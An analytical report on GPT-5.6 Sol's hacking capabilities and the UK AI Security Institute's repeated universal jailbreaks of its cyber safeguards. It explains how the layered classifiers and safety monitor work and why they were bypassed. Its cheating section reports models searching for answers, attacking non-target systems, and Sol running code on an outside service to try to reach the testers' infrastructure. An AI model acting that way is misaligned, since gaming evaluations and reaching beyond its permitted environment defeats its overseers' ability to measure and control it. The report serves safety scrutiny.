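# GPT-5.6 Sol's offensive cyber capabilities and the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak findings

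## What are GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI Security Institute and a universal jailbreak?

GPT-5.6 Sol is an AI model that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released to the public on 9 July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. OpenAI disclosed in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that came with the release, that AISI had found universal jailbreaks of the model's cyber safeguards in every round of testing so far. A universal jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give prohibited help across many different requests. AISI's jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, and they did not appear to reduce the model's skill.

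### The GPT-5.6 family

OpenAI released three GPT‑5.6 models, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol is the most capable and Luna is the fastest. The number marks the generation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the names as tiers that the company plans to keep and update on separate schedules. At launch, a million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) cost $30 from Sol, $15 from Terra and $6 from Luna.

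On 26 June 2026 OpenAI opened a preview of GPT‑5.6, limited at the US government's request to a small group of trusted partners. General release followed thirteen days later through ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the interface developers use to build on OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), subscribers on Plus and higher plans could use Sol, while free users got Terra in Codex and in ChatGPT's workplace tool.

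Each stage had its own system card. In the June card, OpenAI reported its own hacking tests, tests by an outside security firm called Irregular, and an automated search for jailbreaks. The card's sections on cyber capability and safeguards contained nothing from AISI. The July card added AISI's jailbreak findings and its measurements of the model's hacking skill.

Users can set how much effort a GPT-5.6 model puts into a problem. The highest setting, "ultra", runs four copies of the model in parallel by default. Scores tend to rise with effort, so OpenAI plots many of them as curves. A single percentage for Sol is hard to interpret without knowing how much time and text the model was allowed to use.

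### The AI Security Institute

Eastern Eye reports that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It later became the AI Security Institute (AISI). During the Sol testing, it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government then broke up that department and, according to *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet dated 22 July, moved AISI to the Cabinet Office.

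The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation in the heart of government. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Its research includes how much AI systems can help with cyber attacks and how well current safeguards prevent misuse. It tests leading models before and after release, and the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes how developers use the results to strengthen their safeguards.

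AISI gets access to unreleased models by agreement with the companies that make them. A September 2025 post in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* refers to "ongoing voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI". This arrangement lets AISI see models and safeguards that few outsiders can, but what it may examine and what the public hears afterwards depend a good deal on the developer's goodwill.

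### What a model can do and what a user can get

AI models that can hack are able to do more than their safeguards let a user obtain. Similarly, a car may have an engine capable of 250 kilometres an hour and a limiter that holds it to 120. Testing the engine on a workbench would show the higher speed, which a driver on the road could not reach with the limiter on.

Published hacking scores mostly measure a model's underlying ability rather than what the public can get it to do. OpenAI notes that it measured cyber capabilities with reduced safeguards, so an ordinary subscriber who typed in the same tasks could well be refused. AISI made a similar point about its tests of GPT-5.5, the previous model. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute stressed that controlled capability tests need not reflect what the public can use. Conversely,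 a model that refuses every hacking request may still be very good at hacking, and a jailbreak would reveal that ability.

OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different supporting software might reveal more capability than the testers saw. The help the model gives also depends on the user. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted security professionals help that the public version withholds, though monitoring continues and some categories of help stay blocked for everyone.

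It also depends on where OpenAI draws the line between permitted and prohibited security work. The company allows security education, debugging and human-led searches for vulnerabilities. It prohibits the development and indiscriminate spread of advanced malware, as well as some work that can serve both defenders and attackers, such as long automated searches for vulnerabilities and chained attacks on other people's live systems. A programmer may ask Sol to check a piece of code for a bug, but a member of the public may not have it search for flaws on a large scale by itself, even though the two tasks require much of the same knowledge.

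### Jailbreaks, and what makes one universal

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block, much as a caller might talk a bank clerk into skipping an identity check. OpenAI protects Sol with several layers of safeguards: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that look for suspect content while the model is writing, a monitor that reads flagged conversations, enforcement against accounts, and rules about who gets which level of access. If a jailbreak gets past one layer, another may still stop it.

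Many jailbreaks rely on a wording that gets one forbidden answer but fails on the next question. A universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests, though not necessarily all, without being redesigned for each. When private red teams (testers with permission to attack a system so that its owner can improve it) tested Sol's safeguards, OpenAI counted an attack as universal if it produced prohibited output on multiple test examples. The company then tried such attacks on longer hacking tasks and considered those results the more important evidence.

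Length matters because serious misuse of a model for hacking is an agentic task, in which the model plans, uses tools and acts on the results over many steps. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a cyber attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns between user and model. The company argues that if every turn needed its own jailbreak, the model would perform worse and the attacker's costs would rise exponentially. It therefore focuses more on universal jailbreaks than on narrow ones.

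That argument depends on what happens when a step fails. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps, and the attacker has a new trick for each that works 95% of the time, independently of the others. If any failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6%. If the attacker can retry blocked steps, the whole attack takes about 105 tries, which is hardly a deterrent. So the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps only if failures have consequences, such as a banned account or a lost session. A universal jailbreak removes most of the difficulty in either case, because one method works for the whole attack.

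OpenAI expected that some universal jailbreaks would probably exist for any model, including Sol, and aimed to make them take a lot of time and effort to find.

### Exploits, zero-days and the tests that involve them

Software flaws are common, and most do little harm by themselves. An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. Finding flaws and writing exploits are different skills, and a model can be much better at one than at the other.

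A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no repair is available and every system with the flaw is exposed. When a flaw is already public, owners at least have a chance to install a repair. Zero-days in widely used software are therefore far more useful to attackers. OpenAI's risk ratings give heavy weight to a model's ability to find them and to its ability to attack hardened targets, which are systems their owners have configured and defended to resist attack.

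Testers cannot let a model practise hacking on other people's computers, so they build substitutes. The simplest is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a self-contained hacking puzzle that the player solves by retrieving a hidden string of text. In one common type, the string sits on a machine running faulty software, and the player has to exploit the fault over a network to read it. CTFs are easy to score because the player either finds the string or doesn't. But each puzzle is designed to have a solution, and the player knows there is something to find.

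A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a multi-step attack can run safely. It is to a CTF roughly what a flight simulator is to a written exam. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attacker must move from machine to machine, keep track of what it has learned and recover from dead ends. Ranges are still much easier than real attacks. AISI has described its ranges as small, undefended company networks where the attacker already has a foothold, so the attacker doesn't have to break in or avoid being noticed by defenders.

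### High and Critical

OpenAI uses this kind of evidence to assign a rating under its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy it first published in December 2023 for capabilities that could cause severe harm. The framework has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical.

In the system card, OpenAI says a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The model could do this either by automating operations from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating both finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", meaning flaws useful in a real attack.

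The Critical level is much more demanding, and a model can again qualify in either of two ways. It qualifies if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every degree of severity in many well-defended critical systems that people really use, and build working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

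A model can fall short of the higher threshold, Critical, and still have considerable hacking ability. It could discover some previously unknown flaws in real products, or complete long attacks on poorly defended networks, without qualifying, because Critical requires success against many hardened systems or a complete novel attack with almost no direction.

OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna all High and below Critical in cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking had already received the same rating, but this was the first time OpenAI had rated the smaller, faster models in a family High in any category. It based the "below Critical" judgement chiefly on tests of Sol against widely used, hardened software. It inferred that Terra and Luna were also below Critical because both are smaller than Sol and did worse on its proxy tests, including its internal capture-the-flag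 (CTF) challenges.

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model rated Critical also needs adequate safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A jailbreak does not change the rating, which is based on what the model can do, but it calls into question whether the safeguards are adequate. AISI got past the safeguards that OpenAI had judged good enough to justify releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it considered capable of removing bottlenecks for attackers.

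GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer OpenAI's most capable model. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* reports that a newer model, Astra, is the first that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. Thailand's computer emergency team covered the rating in ThaiCERT's *Preparing for Impact* (2026) on 4 September, eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol's general release. OpenAI has also used the Sol name for a different model in the same tier, GPT-6 Sol, which has its own system card on the company's *Deployment safety* page. AISI's jailbreak findings in the July card concern GPT-5.6 Sol and the safeguards OpenAI had built around it by that month.

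## What did the Institute report about the jailbreaks?

OpenAI describes AISI's attacks on Sol's safeguards in one seven-sentence paragraph late in the long July system card. According to OpenAI, AISI often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak and expects further testing to turn up similar ones. In the card's opening list of the six most important things to know, OpenAI mentions that outside testers looked for gaps and that it fixes jailbreaks as people report them, but doesn't say how often AISI got past the safeguards.

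### OpenAI's account, claim by claim

AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds, with AISI attacking the safeguards and reporting the jailbreaks it found, and OpenAI changing the system in response before AISI attacked again. OpenAI says that AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain "in all rounds thus far". These repeated successes are more worrying than they would be against an unchanged system, because AISI still got past the safeguards after OpenAI had had several chances to fix them, with detailed knowledge of what had gone wrong. "Thus far" means up to 9 July, when OpenAI published the card. OpenAI added a passage about a different kind of attack on 3 August, but the AISI paragraph still describes the position at launch.

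Some of the jailbreaks worked on long agentic tasks, and OpenAI gives vulnerability discovery and exploit development as examples. Others may have worked only on shorter requests. The ones that worked on long tasks are the most serious, because OpenAI's monitoring should make such tasks especially hard to complete. A classifier flags anything related to cybersecurity, then a second monitor, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, reads it and blocks answers that break the rules. Almost every message in a long hacking task concerns cybersecurity, so the safety reasoner should check the task dozens of times, and a jailbreak has to keep working through every check.

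AISI often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak. That could mean elapsed time or total labour, which differ if several people worked together. Experience probably helped. OpenAI says that many of its private testers build up knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI had already found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours. AISI might also have used an automated attack it announced in February 2026, which generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, but OpenAI does not say whether AISI used it on Sol.

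A few hours is not especially quick compared with earlier models. AISI's Xander Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, though testers had still broken every system. The comparison with Sol is rough because times vary widely with the kind of help the tester wants. Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. "Within hours" is also too vague to show whether Sol's safeguards took longer to break than GPT-5.5's.

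OpenAI says the jailbreaks "appeared to preserve the model's capabilities" on public tests of offensive hacking. This matters because a jailbreak can make a model comply but leave it unable to do difficult work. OpenAI's own automated search also found a jailbreak that barely reduced Sol's skill, so AISI's result is not the only one of its kind.

OpenAI writes that as of launch it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" AISI reported. It says more firmly that it mitigated all the jailbreaks from its private testers before launch. It may have meant the same thing in both cases, but "has worked to" leaves open whether some of AISI's jailbreaks still worked, perhaps less reliably, on 9 July. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says it generally reproduces, mitigates and then retests reported jailbreaks, so it presumably checked its own fixes.

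Even complete repairs would have covered only the jailbreaks AISI had found. OpenAI adds that AISI expects further red teaming to find similar ones. AISI had good grounds for this forecast, since it had found more jailbreaks after OpenAI responded to its earlier reports. The forecast also fits AISI's record with other models. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of AISI's first trends report, says that every system AISI had tested remained open to some form of bypass, even though safeguards were improving.

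### Four private red teams

Four private organisations, which OpenAI does not name, also attacked the safeguards. They got access on 3 June and tested for more than a month, using both human experts and automated methods. They looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, in biology as well as cybersecurity. When an attack produced prohibited output on several short examples, OpenAI tried it on CyberGym and ExploitBench, two sets of longer hacking tasks, to see whether it would keep working through a whole task. OpenAI adjusted its policies and safeguards as the findings came in.

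OpenAI does not say how many universal jailbreaks the four private teams found, or whether any worked on the longer tasks, so their results are hard to compare with AISI's. Knowing the order of the tests would help, but OpenAI gives no dates for AISI's rounds. If AISI's last round came after OpenAI had dealt with the private teams' findings, then AISI found weaknesses that four experienced teams had missed or that OpenAI's fixes had not covered. If that round came earlier, the private teams' work may have led to fixes for some of the weaknesses AISI had used.

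In either case, the statement that OpenAI mitigated all the private findings covers only known jailbreaks. OpenAI calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models" and planned to continue internal and external testing after launch.

### Whose account this is

Everything above about AISI's results on Sol comes from OpenAI, whose paragraph paraphrases AISI's forecast and doesn't quote AISI at all. As of 25 November 2026, AISI's list of its own posts had no entry on Sol's jailbreaks. AISI has written about other OpenAI models, including a post on GPT-5.5's hacking skill and one in September on unauthorised attacks that GPT-6 Astra carried out in simulations.

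In its 21 July newsletter, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, the American non-profit Center for AI Safety wrote that AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks "within hours", but that phrase is OpenAI's. The newsletter also reports that OpenAI says it addressed the jailbreaks before release, but omits that AISI expected more of the same kind, which makes the matter sound more settled than it was.

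Performance Golf's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol may have security flaws similar to Anthropic's Fable model* (2026), an AI-written summary of news from 10 July, cites unnamed experts as concerned that patching particular jailbreaks does nothing about undiscovered ones. The concern is reasonable, but a summary like this adds no evidence to what OpenAI had already published.

The unflattering parts of OpenAI's account are probably accurate, because the company had little reason to exaggerate findings that show an outside body repeatedly defeating the safeguards on a product it was about to sell to the public. I would be more careful with the parts that soften the findings, such as the description of the repairs, because OpenAI is the only judge of its own work in those parts.

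### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The paragraph on AISI's jailbreaks contains no figures. OpenAI treats some of AISI's other results differently in the same card: for the tests of whether Sol would sabotage AI safety research, it gives percentages for Sol and for two earlier models. The main gaps on the jailbreaks are these:

- The number of rounds, their dates and the number of jailbreaks found in each. "Several" rounds could mean three or ten. If AISI needed two hours in the first round and twenty in the last, OpenAI's changes were working, and if the times stayed flat they were not.
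- The success rates. A universal jailbreak might work on nearly every prohibited request or on a fraction of them, and on a long task it might succeed at every second attempt or every fiftieth.
- The public benchmarks AISI used, and Sol's scores on them with and without the jailbreaks.
- The exact system AISI attacked. The private teams used a connection that mirrored the behaviour of the real product. OpenAI does not say whether AISI did too, or whether AISI's accounts could be suspended for suspicious activity.
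- Any AISI test of the final system, with all the repairs in place.

OpenAI has a good reason to withhold some details. Its public description of the safeguards summarises an internal report and leaves out information that might help attackers. The jailbreaks themselves are plainly that kind of information, and success rates against particular layers might be too. It is much harder to see how an attacker could use the number of rounds or the name of a public benchmark.

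The most serious gap is that the card gives no result from AISI for Sol's repaired system, although OpenAI promised further testing with AISI. With GPT-5.5, a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying OpenAI's final repairs, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

OpenAI says in *GPT-5.6 August Updates* that it released a new version of Sol with the same set of safeguards, while the July version stayed in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work. AISI's findings are therefore relevant to both versions, but they may not apply exactly to the new one. Some of the classifiers read patterns in a model's internal activity, and OpenAI trains those classifiers separately for each model.

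### Could an outside attacker do the same?

AISI had grey-box access, meaning it had some inside information that an outside attacker would lack. It could see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt, and it could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought, the written reasoning that leads to a verdict. It also had the exact wording of the policy. The private teams also saw the labels and the reasoning, but OpenAI does not list the exact policy wording among the things it gave them.

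OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have this information. It says this access let the private teams probe likely weak points far more systematically than they could have through ordinary use of the product. This is a fair objection to reading "within hours" as the time a criminal would need. The security site Penligent similarly notes that AISI's success in every round does not establish that every public interaction with GPT-5.6 can be jailbroken.

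AISI's inside information makes a jailbreak easier to find, but someone who already has a working one can use it without reading the safety reasoner's thoughts. AISI's access is therefore no reason to think that outsiders cannot find a jailbreak.

How strong the safeguards are in practice depends on how much longer an outsider would need than AISI. If AISI took five hours and working without inside information is a hundred times slower, an outsider would need 500 hours. That is about three months of full-time work for one person, or a little over a week for a team of ten, which would put off a casual user but probably not a state hacking unit. If the search were ten thousand times slower, it would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, and the safeguards would be strong in practice despite AISI's results. OpenAI gives no estimate of this factor. An equally skilled team could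 estimate it by attacking the public product without inside information and comparing its time with AISI's.

An outsider also faces difficulties that the hours of work do not measure. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds and can restrict, suspend or ban them. Someone searching by trial and error would probably be flagged many times. How much this slows a determined attacker depends on how easily they can get new accounts. OpenAI also has a rapid response team, so a jailbreak that spreads publicly may not last long, though one that its finder keeps secret and uses sparingly could last much longer.

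The difficulty of finding a jailbreak hinders some of the attackers OpenAI is worried about more than others. Capable organisations, such as mid-tier states and cybercrime operations, have the resources for a long search and might attempt a severe attack on industrial control systems or international banking. Moderately skilled individuals and small groups, who attack large numbers of poorly defended targets, mostly lack those resources, probably, but they could use a jailbreak that somebody else had found and passed on. The difficulty therefore protects against this second group only as long as the people who find jailbreaks keep them private.

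## How well did GPT-5.6 Sol do in the Institute's own hacking tests?

GPT-5.6 Sol completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in seven out of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5. On AISI's hardest hacking puzzles, Sol scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 85%. Sol failed all ten attempts at attacking a second, better-protected simulated network.

These tests measured Sol's hacking skill, and the scores do not show how much of that skill a user could access. OpenAI's July system card reports them separately from AISI's jailbreaks and does not say that AISI used a jailbreak to run them. AISI may not have needed one, because as a trusted testing partner it can switch off developers' cyber classifiers to measure what a model can do, according to its incident report on another exercise. The seven-in-ten result therefore does not estimate how often a member of the public with a jailbreak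 would succeed.

### The expert puzzles

AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels of difficulty. The tasks cover finding and exploiting flaws, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites, and cryptography. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) equates the top level, expert, with ten or more years of cybersecurity experience. AISI says no model could complete an expert task before April 2025.

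OpenAI reports that Sol scored 95.0% ± 9.8 on the expert tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% ± 11.6, but does not explain the plus-or-minus figures. If they are 95% confidence intervals, as such figures usually are, the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, so chance could account for it. This margin assumes the two scores are independent. Comparing the models task by task would probably be more precise, but OpenAI does not publish the results for each task.

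The puzzles also leave little room to measure improvement, because a model at 95% can gain only five more points. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 could already reliably solve all six of the institute's longest tasks, each of which AISI estimates would take a human expert at least eight hours. One of the six needed more than AISI's standard allowance of 2.5 million tokens. The expert score is good evidence that Sol is highly skilled at isolated tasks, but it is little help in judging how far Sol is ahead of GPT-5.5.

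### Why GPT-5.5 has two expert scores

In the July card, Sol scored 95.0% on AISI's expert tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0%, a difference of ten points. Digital Watch had given GPT-5.5's score as 71.4% in April, so comparing Sol with that figure would show an improvement of almost 24 points instead of ten.

Several things could have raised GPT-5.5's score between April and July. AISI had 95 tasks in April and 96 by July, and it sometimes uses a 70-task subset to compare new models with old ones. The subset has only eight expert tasks, each worth 12.5 percentage points of the expert score, so swapping one or two could change that score substantially. AISI has also run the tasks with caps of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per attempt, and models generally solve more with the larger cap. GPT-5.5 itself may also have changed. OpenAI says that its comparison figures for older models come from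 recent versions of them, though it is unclear whether that applies to AISI's figures.

The scores for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a rival model, have the same problem. AISI first reported that it succeeded on 73% of expert tasks, but in the April comparison with GPT-5.5 it scored 68.6%. A change in the test seems a more likely explanation than a drop in the model's ability. Until AISI says which tasks and budgets it used each time, the only safe comparisons are between scores published side by side.

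### What a model has to do in a cyber range

The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company, is a much longer test than any of the puzzles. The company's network has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI has allowed models up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

The steps form a chain, so a single obstacle that the model cannot get past ends the attack. This makes the completion rate very sensitive to small differences in reliability. If a model had the same chance of eventually getting past each of the 32 steps, it would need a 95.1% chance per step to finish them all 20% of the time, and a 98.9% chance to finish 70% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a model can go from two completions to seven without any dramatic change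 in its hacking knowledge.

The improvement may come mainly from persistence rather than hacking skill, though the difference doesn't matter to a company under attack. AISI points out that a model's progress through a range is not enough to tell whether it stalled because it could not do the next step or because it could not keep up a long plan. OpenAI describes Sol as more persistent than GPT-5.5, and a model that keeps going for longer would do better on The Last Ones even if it had learned nothing new about hacking.

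### Seven out of ten against two out of ten

Ten attempts per model is a small sample, so the difference could be luck. A two-sided Fisher exact test calculates how often two equally good models would differ by at least this much. The two models had nine successes in 20 attempts between them. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine attempts succeeded, and in 11,720 of them the successes split at least as unevenly as seven to two, in either direction. Equally good models would therefore produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07), which just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

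If we start with no view about either model's completion rate, these results make it about 98% likely that Sol's is higher. The 7% figure is not the chance that Sol is no better. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and Sol could be several times as reliable as GPT-5.5 or only slightly more reliable. Standard 95% intervals for the true completion rates are about 40% to 89% for Sol and 6% to 51% for GPT-5.5.

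In May, AISI reported three completions for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's July card lists two. OpenAI does not explain the difference, which could come from a second batch of ten attempts. Counting the one extra completion raises the p-value from 0.07 to 0.18.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | April and July 2026 |
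| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | July 2026 |

The trend across models is clearer than the gap between any two of them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and within about three months Sol was completing it in more than half of its attempts.

How much the extra reliability helps an attacker depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A full 100-million-token attempt cost AISI roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. Sol's price may be quite different, but an attempt would probably still cost far less than 20 hours of an expert's time. If failure has no other consequences, the attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries, while one that succeeds 70% of the time has a 91% chance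 in two. GPT-5.5 was therefore already nearly as dangerous as Sol in the hands of a patient attacker on an unmonitored network. Sol's reliability matters more where a failed attempt might alert someone.

### Doing Life, the range Sol did not finish

AISI's other published range result for Sol is on Doing Life, a 23-step attack. Sol reached step 21 in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 reached it in one. This difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.58), so the result alone is almost no evidence that Sol is the better model.

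The Doing Life result is more useful as a sign of where Sol struggles. That range's network has more protection than the one in The Last Ones, including antivirus software on every machine, and its designers have switched off older, less secure ways for the machines to communicate. OpenAI's summary of AISI's results describes the two ranges as similar in difficulty overall, but Sol completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts and Doing Life in none of ten. If Sol's true completion rate on Doing Life were also 70%, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about six in a million.

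The extra protection is an obvious possible cause of the failures, but the published results don't show which steps stopped the model. Sol got stuck before step 21 in seven of the ten attempts, so it also had trouble earlier in the attack. Ten failures don't show that Sol can never finish, since a model with a true completion rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. The test also allows no human help, whereas a skilled criminal whose model had reached step 21 could try to do the last two steps themselves.

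### What AISI concluded

AISI judged that Sol can attack "at least small scale enterprise networks" with weak security if it already has access and someone has told it to attack. Weak security here means no active defences, little monitoring and a slow response to incidents. AISI also warned that its simulated networks are materially simpler and smaller than real ones.

The words "at least" make this a minimum. There is some reason to think Sol could do more, because AISI found in May that recent models would probably keep improving with more than 100 million tokens. OpenAI does not give the token limit for Sol's attempts, so it is hard to say how close they came to the model's best.

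The finding covers only cases where Sol starts after the break-in and someone has told it to attack. Starting after the break-in limits the finding less than it seems to, because an attacker who already has a way in, or can buy one, needs the model only for the rest of the attack. Because Sol was told to attack, the result doesn't show what a model might do on its own initiative.

I think the tests' biggest limit is that they don't require stealth. AISI's ranges have no defenders, so a model can set off any number of alerts without being stopped. In a real company, a competent security team might disconnect a machine by step five of the same 32-step attack. The security firm Irregular, which also tested Sol, found that it still had weaknesses in operational security. AISI's completion rates therefore don't measure the chance of a successful attack on a well-run company. They are more worrying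 for a small business with no security staff, which might not notice a noisy attacker for days.

AISI's range results are compatible with OpenAI's rating of Sol as High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI needs other evidence to support the rating. The Last Ones is not one of the "reasonably hardened targets" in OpenAI's definition of High. Doing Life is closer to one, but Sol did not complete it.

### Sol and its competitors

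Claude Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model when OpenAI released Sol. The text of AISI's July post on open-weight models does not discuss either model, but they can be roughly compared through Mythos Preview. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones six times in ten, and Sol completed it seven times, which is no real difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes the model as only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview on its cyber evaluations. Sol and Mythos 5 are therefore probably in the same class, but this evidence does not show which is ahead.

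The newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, another AISI range, in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had failed to solve it in April. OpenAI gives no Cooling Tower result for Sol.

Models whose weights anyone can download were well behind the leading closed models on these ranges. AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months. GLM-5.2, the best such model AISI tested for its July post, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then stalled. A newer downloadable model, Kimi K3, was also significantly below the leading models in preliminary tests, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre.

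### Cheating in the tests

OpenAI reports that Sol tried to cheat in 12% of its samples in AISI's cyber tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. Common examples were searching the internet for the solution, attacking a system that was not the target, and probing the testing software in case it leaked the answer. Every model AISI checked cheated some of the time, though AISI had not prompted any of them to.

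To find the attempts, AISI used another AI model to read each run and flag suspicious actions. AISI had tuned this monitor to reduce false alarms and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

In one attempt, Sol went beyond the test environment. AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task, which made it unsolvable, and Sol kept trying to get around the problem. It eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure, and this set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. AISI has since tightened its security.

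It is unclear whether Sol cheats more or less than GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's post as 12.6% for Sol and 11.4% for GPT-5.5, whereas OpenAI's card shows a higher rate for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate in AISI's post, 14.1% of 475 runs, and Mythos Preview the lowest, 7.8%. If Sol and GPT-5.5 had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, chance could easily produce gaps of one to three points between them. AISI could also read Sol's full reasoning but not GPT-5.5's, which may have made Sol's attempts easier to catch.

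Cheating could inflate the capability scores, because a model that finds a puzzle's answer online has not shown that it can solve the puzzle, and a real company's network has no answer to look up. AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in them. That assurance may not cover Sol's scores, which appeared in OpenAI's card and not in a post by AISI, though AISI probably checked them before sending them to OpenAI. Cheating is unlikely to explain Sol's lead over GPT-5.5, because the two models tried it about equally often.

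Checking for cheating is likely to get harder. Asking the models is unreliable, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, had a worse problem with cheating when it tested Sol on software tasks. It detected so much that it did not consider its result a robust measure of what Sol can do.

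Some of this behaviour is also evidence of skill. A model that breaks into the testing software instead of the assigned target has failed AISI's test, but it has still shown a hacking ability that a criminal could use.

### Later models

Public range results lag behind new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, includes tests by Irregular but no results from AISI's ranges. Astra would very probably do better than Sol on those ranges, because it averaged 59% on Irregular's long attack scenarios, 32 percentage points higher than Sol.

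Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, covers four cyber capability tests, none of them from the AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic reports that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. As of 25 November 2026, AISI had listed no post since July with a title announcing a cyber range result for a newer model.

AISI may have less reason to publish such results than it did in April. When it first reported on Mythos Preview, it expected that undefended ranges would soon stop distinguishing between the best models. A model slightly better than Sol could complete The Last Ones in nine or ten out of ten attempts, and the range could not measure further improvement after that. In May, AISI said it was developing harder ranges and adding active defences to them.

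## Can GPT-5.6 Sol find and exploit unknown flaws in real software?

GPT-5.6 Sol can find previously unknown flaws in current, widely used software, and it has turned some of them into working attacks. Against well-defended targets, it is much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It has not produced a complete exploit against the heavily defended software that OpenAI tested it on, even in research runs lasting several days. AISI's jailbreaks allowed both vulnerability discovery and exploit development.

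### From a flaw to a working exploit

An attack on software usually has three stages. The attacker first finds a flaw and shows that it is real, typically with an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. The attacker then uses the flaw to gain partial control, such as the ability to read or change memory that should be out of reach. Finally, a complete exploit runs the attacker's own code or reaches protected data despite the target's defences.

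Many flaws never get past the first stage. A crash may only stop the program, and modern software has several defences that make it hard for an attacker to do more. One is a sandbox, which confines part of a program to keep damage there from spreading.

Most of OpenAI's tests cover one or two of the stages and use flaws that others had already reported. The system card shows many results as charts, so most of the scores below come from the launch announcement.

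| Test | What the model has to do | Size | Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal CTF set | Solve hacking puzzles | 63 challenges | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in web applications | 34 of 40 challenges | Over 90%, read from a chart | No figure in the text |
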